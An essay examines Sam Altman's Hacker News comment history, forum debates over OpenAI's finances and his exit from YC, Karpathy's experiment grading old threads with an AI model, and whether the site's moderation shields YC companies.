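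Woolf thought OpenAI was losing millions of dollars by letting people use ChatGPT for free, though he thought this was why it had become so popular. He also noticed that the API undercut OpenAI's own $20 monthly subscription. At the new price, $20 bought 10 million tokens, more than almost anyone could use by typing into a chat window. So OpenAI could make a small profit on the API and still lose a lot of money overall.

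The user who welcomed Altman back asked him to explain how OpenAI made money on it, and thought many people on the forum would like to know. The stored list has no answer from Altman.

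## How other users and moderators have treated his record

The user who welcomed Altman back in 2023 linked to his 2021 promise to dang and counted the days since. That reply, in the stored list of sama's comments, is the only clear case of someone citing one of his Hacker News comments in a later thread, and it was a friendly joke. In the angrier threads since then, users have cited things he said on X or to journalists, or things other people remember him saying. Many have just given their opinion of him without citing anything.

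This is partly because he wrote little on the forum about the subjects people now argue over. His surviving comments contain one line about OpenAI's profits and nothing about its board.

### Whether OpenAI makes money on its answers

In August 2025 the user abathologist joked that OpenAI's "secret sauce" included billions of dollars in losses, about $5 billion in 2024. Another user replied that OpenAI would break even if it stopped research and only served its existing models. A third mocked the idea of an AI lab without research. A fourth explained that the second user had meant that inference, the work of answering requests, was not causing the losses.

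The user gitremote disagreed and linked to a post on X from that January, in which Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT Pro subscriptions because people used them "much more than we expected". Pro cost $200 a month and included access to OpenAI's video generator and unlimited use of o1, its latest model at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had chosen the price himself and thought it would make money.

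This is compatible with his 2023 comment about making a little money, which was probably about the ChatGPT API. The API charged developers for each token, while Pro charged a flat fee, so the same model could be profitable through the API and unprofitable through a subscription. Suppose a million tokens cost OpenAI $10 to process. If a developer pays $11 per million, OpenAI earns a dollar on every million. If a subscriber pays $200 a month, OpenAI makes money only if the subscriber uses fewer than 20 million tokens that month. These were also different models, nearly two years apart, and o1 used many more tokens because it worked through a problem before answering.

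gitremote drew the same distinction between charging by the token and renting out a service by the month. The X post is good evidence that inference contributed to OpenAI's losses, as gitremote had claimed. It doesn't show that inference lost money overall, because Pro was only one of OpenAI's products. Nobody in the thread mentioned the 2023 comment, which would not have settled the matter either.

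One user was sure that inference was "very profitable" because of batching. A chip that answers many requests together can load the model's parameters once for all of them, which makes each answer much cheaper. Another user doubted this could work now that ChatGPT remembers facts about each person. But those facts are extra text in the request, and the parameters are the same for everyone, so memory raises the cost without preventing batching. Batching could make inference profitable for OpenAI, but nobody had the figures to show that it did. oblio thought outsiders would not know until one of the big AI companies published its accounts, and bet that they were losing money either way.

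Altman made a broader claim at a dinner with journalists that month, saying OpenAI would be profitable if not for the cost of training new models. According to the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork, he turned to Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, for confirmation, and Lightcap indicated only that they were close. One Hacker News user concluded that OpenAI was losing money even on inference. Another pointed out that a company can earn much more from inference than it spends on it and still make a loss before training costs. The second user was right, since a company also has to pay for salaries, offices and marketing. But Altman had claimed that OpenAI would be profitable even after those costs, and Lightcap seemed less sure of this than he was.

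### Why he left YC

In September 2025 OpenAI announced Grove, a five-week programme for people who might start AI companies, including some without an idea yet. A saved copy of the Hacker News thread shows 178 points and about 160 comments. Several users thought Altman was rebuilding YC inside OpenAI, and one asked whether anyone had ever found out why he was no longer at YC.

One user answered that Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston had made Altman choose between YC and OpenAI, and linked to a post by Graham on X. Elsewhere in the thread, another user wrote that YC had fired Altman. When someone flatly denied this, the accuser weakened the claim, saying that several YC alumni had told them Altman had been asked to resign. The accuser admitted having no official source and suspected that Graham's account was public relations. The user who had denied the firing objected that the accuser had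 stated something confidently without knowing it, and the accuser agreed.

The accuser also said that Altman had claimed to be YC's chairman when he was not. But YC itself had presented him as chairman in its March 2019 announcement, though by May Altman was describing himself as a future adviser.

Seven months later, The New Yorker published a longer account of his departure in an investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow co-wrote, and a Hacker News user quoted the passage. According to that account, by 2018 several YC partners were so frustrated with Altman's behaviour that they complained to Graham. Graham and Livingston then had a frank conversation with Altman. Afterwards, Graham told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice.

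This version and Graham's public one agree that Graham and Livingston pressed Altman to make a decision and that he accepted he would go. They differ on why Graham and Livingston pressed him. If the two only wanted a president who worked full time, the choice they gave him was not a judgement on his conduct. If the partners' complaints were the main reason, "asked to resign" is closer to the truth. Both may have played a part. No one in the stored copy of either thread mentions Altman's farewell comment on the forum, in which he said he would still be involved.

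One user in the Grove thread also defended OpenAI, asking why a forum run by YC was so hostile to a company with such close ties to YC. Others answered that users' opinions are their own and that OpenAI had lost people's goodwill by abandoning its original mission. The defender argued that OpenAI could not compete with Google while giving everything away, and that it had recently released a strong model for anyone to download. One critic thought the model had been trained to do well on tests and was much less useful in practice.

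Another user thought the worst thing OpenAI had done was Altman's attempt to persuade the US government to regulate AI, which the user believed was meant to keep competitors out. The defender pointed out that most of the proposed rules would apply to the largest models, and so to OpenAI before any small company. That is fair, but a large company can more easily afford the lawyers and testing such rules require, and a small one would face the rules as soon as it caught up. None of this shows Altman's motive, since a person who sincerely thought AI was dangerous would have asked for much the same rules.

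### The New Yorker thread

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, the Hacker News thread about it reached 5,710 points, the highest score in Plushcap's list of stories about OpenAI. The story about GPT-4 reached 4,091. The New Yorker's investigation led users to discuss the dismissal again in April 2026, and Farrow answered questions about the investigation in the thread.

One user recalled Altman saying publicly that it was important for the board to be able to fire him, and noted that when it did, he got his job back very quickly. This is a stronger use of his words than most, because he was talking about that very power. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but he was chief executive again five days later, so the right meant much less in practice than his statement suggested.

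Most of the other Altman remarks that users quoted came from the article, which often relied on other people's memories or notes. In one passage, Altman told Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, then both at OpenAI, that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. They brought in the executive, who denied it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Much of this comes from Dario Amodei's notes. Notes from the time are better evidence than a recollection years later, but Amodei was a party to the quarrel and now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

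The article attributed one of Altman's remarks to a person with knowledge of the conversation, and gave Altman's statement that he did not remember it in parentheses. A reader asked Farrow whether presenting it this way meant the reporters were confident in their source. The stored copy has no usernames, but one comment that must be Farrow's describes a meeting of nearly eight hours to go through the text sentence by sentence, and adds that more was known about "that subject" than was on the page. It isn't clear which question he was answering, and even if it was this one, readers would have to trust him about evidence they could not see.

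After many hours of interviews, Farrow thought Altman's real goal was something like "winning", and that Altman probably believed, to some extent, that gaining power himself would lead to abundance for everyone. Farrow thought critics were right to see a tension between this concern for humanity and the speed at which Altman wanted to develop AI.

Some readers defended Altman. One liked him a lot more after reading the article, because it showed a person under great pressure who still made the important decisions. Farrow replied that this reaction was uncommon but that he wanted people to be able to read the facts that way. Another reader found nothing in the article that made Altman worse than other technology executives, and thought that any replacement would face the same pressure to make a profit.

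Another user pointed out that this defence depends on how Altman compares with other people in his position. Concentrating on him makes sense if he lies more than they do, and is a distraction otherwise. The article could not settle this by itself, because reporters had not spent eighteen months investigating the others. Several people thought the comparison was irrelevant because nobody should have so much power, however honest they are.

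Much of the thread was only opinion. One user said they did not need to read the article to know that Altman could not be trusted, and others judged from a distance that he was a sociopath. Another complained that the reporters had spent thousands of words on gossip when they should have examined how a few companies were coming to control the world's computing power.

### Grading old comments with hindsight

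In December 2025, Karpathy tried to judge the forum's old comments more systematically. He took the thirty front-page stories from each day of December 2015, 930 threads in all. His program gave each thread's article and comments to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could also search the web. Karpathy asked the model to summarise the discussion, find out what had happened since, and name the most prescient and most wrong comments. It then graded individual users and scored the whole thread from 0 to 10 for how interesting it was in retrospect. The run took about an hour and cost $58, or roughly six cents a thread.

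OpenAI's launch thread scored 10 for interest, the only story on Karpathy's page for that day to do so. The score does not measure whether the commenters were right. An OpenAI model assigned it, although another company's model would probably have rated the launch as interesting too.

There is no sign that the model graded Altman. Karpathy congratulated the ten highest-ranked users by name, and sama was not one of them. Altman could be further down, but the stored copy of the full ranking has lost its usernames. Karpathy published the program's intermediate results, so searching them for "sama" would settle the question. Readers could also replay the launch thread with a tool by the user jasonthorsness that shows how old discussions developed.

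The thread about Karpathy's experiment reached 636 points and 261 comments. The user xpe was not surprised that Karpathy could build it quickly with a language model's help, but warned that the speed had drawbacks. xpe thought the analysis had substantial flaws, beginning with what it counted as a prediction. In xpe's experience, only a tiny fraction of Hacker News comments make a claim that events could prove false. One commenter had written that there would be no more AI winters, meaning periods when interest and funding collapse. xpe pointed out that this claim has no end date, so no one can ever mark it as correct.

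The grades support this criticism. In *Hall of Fame*, Karpathy reproduces the model's reason for each grade. One user received an A for correctly explaining that an electron gun stays still while its beam moves, which was already true in 2015. Another received a C for submitting a story, with the note "no visible prediction or strong stance in this thread". A high average may therefore reflect knowledge of computers rather than foresight.

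Another critic objected that Karpathy had presented the results without suggesting that anybody check them. The critic accepted that the stakes were low here, but they would be higher if someone used the same method to judge a named person's honesty or foresight. The method could go wrong with Altman's 2020 comment on GPT-3, because a model could give him an A for expecting powerful tools before AGI or a lower grade for dwelling on the distance to AGI, depending on which sentence it treated as the prediction.

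Karpathy concluded more broadly from the experiment that people write online as if nobody will ever read it all, and he expected AI to make reading it all almost free. At six cents a thread, anyone could afford to have AI examine every discussion Altman joined.

### Does the forum protect people connected to YC?

Users have suspected for years that Hacker News hides stories that embarrass YC. Altman announced in 2015 that the forum would be editorially independent. dang says the rule is that moderators intervene less when a story is about YC or a company it funded. He has called this the first rule of moderation on the site and says Graham drilled it into him.

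In November 2016, while Altman was president of YC, Steve Huffman, the chief executive of YC-funded Reddit, admitted to altering users' comments that criticised him. The Hacker News thread about it dropped down the page, and a user asked whether the moderators were responsible. The moderator dang replied that they had not known the thread existed. The forum's flamewar detector, software that lowers the rank of overheated discussions, had pushed it down. He reduced the penalty but also replaced the submitted title with a sentence from the linked page, removing any mention of Reddit's chief executive.

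Users thought the new title hid what had happened, and one accused dang of suppressing the story because he was Huffman's friend. dang said they had been introduced once, years before, and that restoring original wording was routine. He eventually put the submitter's title back. By then the thread had more than 600 points and 600 comments, so the story had not been buried. The complaint about the title was better founded, because even a routine edit can make a story less noticeable, and the rule called for fewer edits to stories like this one.

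During that argument dang also justified the rule by saying that favouring YC would not even help YC and would be "just idiotic". The forum is valuable to YC because programmers trust it, and they would trust it less if they caught the moderators protecting its owner. This is a good reason not to suppress a famous story, but a weaker reason not to suppress an obscure one that nobody would miss.

The rule also has an exception. In January 2023 dang explained that moderators usually push down complaints about a company's customer service because they are repetitive. This practice conflicted with the rule when YC had funded the company. After users objected to the number of such threads, the moderators began pushing down the ones about YC companies more, though still less than complaints about other companies. Moderators have to decide whether a story is a repetitive complaint or important news,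 and people who dislike YC may disagree with their decision.

In October 2024 olalonde submitted *The AI startup drama that's damaging Y Combinator's reputation*. According to the article, a blog post critical of YC had reached the top of Hacker News, and then the site "seems to have manually dropped" it. dang restated the rule in reply. A sudden fall in rank is evidence that something happened, but a moderator, a software penalty or a burst of user flags can each cause one.

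The best-documented case is from March 2026. The user freddykruger had submitted *Delve*, an article accusing a YC-funded company of selling fake proof that its customers met security standards. The story did not reach the front page, and several users suspected the site was burying it. dang wrote that he had woken up to these accusations without having heard of the story. He found that two submissions of it had set off the voting ring detector, which looks for groups who have arranged to vote for a post. The moderators merged the two threads, removed the penalty and put the story on the front page about a day after freddykruger submitted it. YC later cut ties with the company, which led to another thread in April, *Delve removed from Y Combinator*.

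The user sebmellen, who had submitted the article separately, suggested an innocent explanation for the penalty. When someone submits a link that is already on the site, the software sends them to the existing post and counts this as a vote, so many honest submissions might look like a voting ring. dang replied that just 10% of the votes had come that way, though only the moderators can see where votes come from. He did not know whether there had been a voting ring.

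Much the same happened to the New Yorker thread a few weeks later. The flamewar detector penalized it, and a user was amazed to find Farrow's comments so far down the page while an old article about eels had six times the points. dang removed the penalty as soon as he saw the thread, but he had come across it by chance and nearly skipped it because the title looked like flamebait. He would normally have changed such a title, but he left it alone because of the connection to YC, even though he thought its question had provoked the bad comments that triggered the detector.

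In all three cases the moderators reversed a penalty on an embarrassing story, which is strong evidence that they had no policy of protecting YC. But the rule only restrains moderators. Software and users' flags can lower a story's rank first, and it can lose most of its audience before a moderator notices. The public cases are also the ones where somebody complained or dang happened to look, so they can't show how many similar stories stayed hidden.

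Outsiders can check some of this. Independent sites record how a story's votes and rank change over time, and a submitter's page shows the original posting time even after moderators have given the story a new timestamp and a second chance. But outsiders cannot see who flagged a story or which penalties it received, and moderators' actions are not publicly logged. The forum's public data also omits dead and flagged posts because, as dang explained in a comment that Willison quoted in August 2024, other sites had been displaying them as ordinary posts. Omitting them is a reasonable way to keep abuse from spreading, but it removes many of the posts needed to test whether criticism of YC or Altman disappears more often than other criticism.
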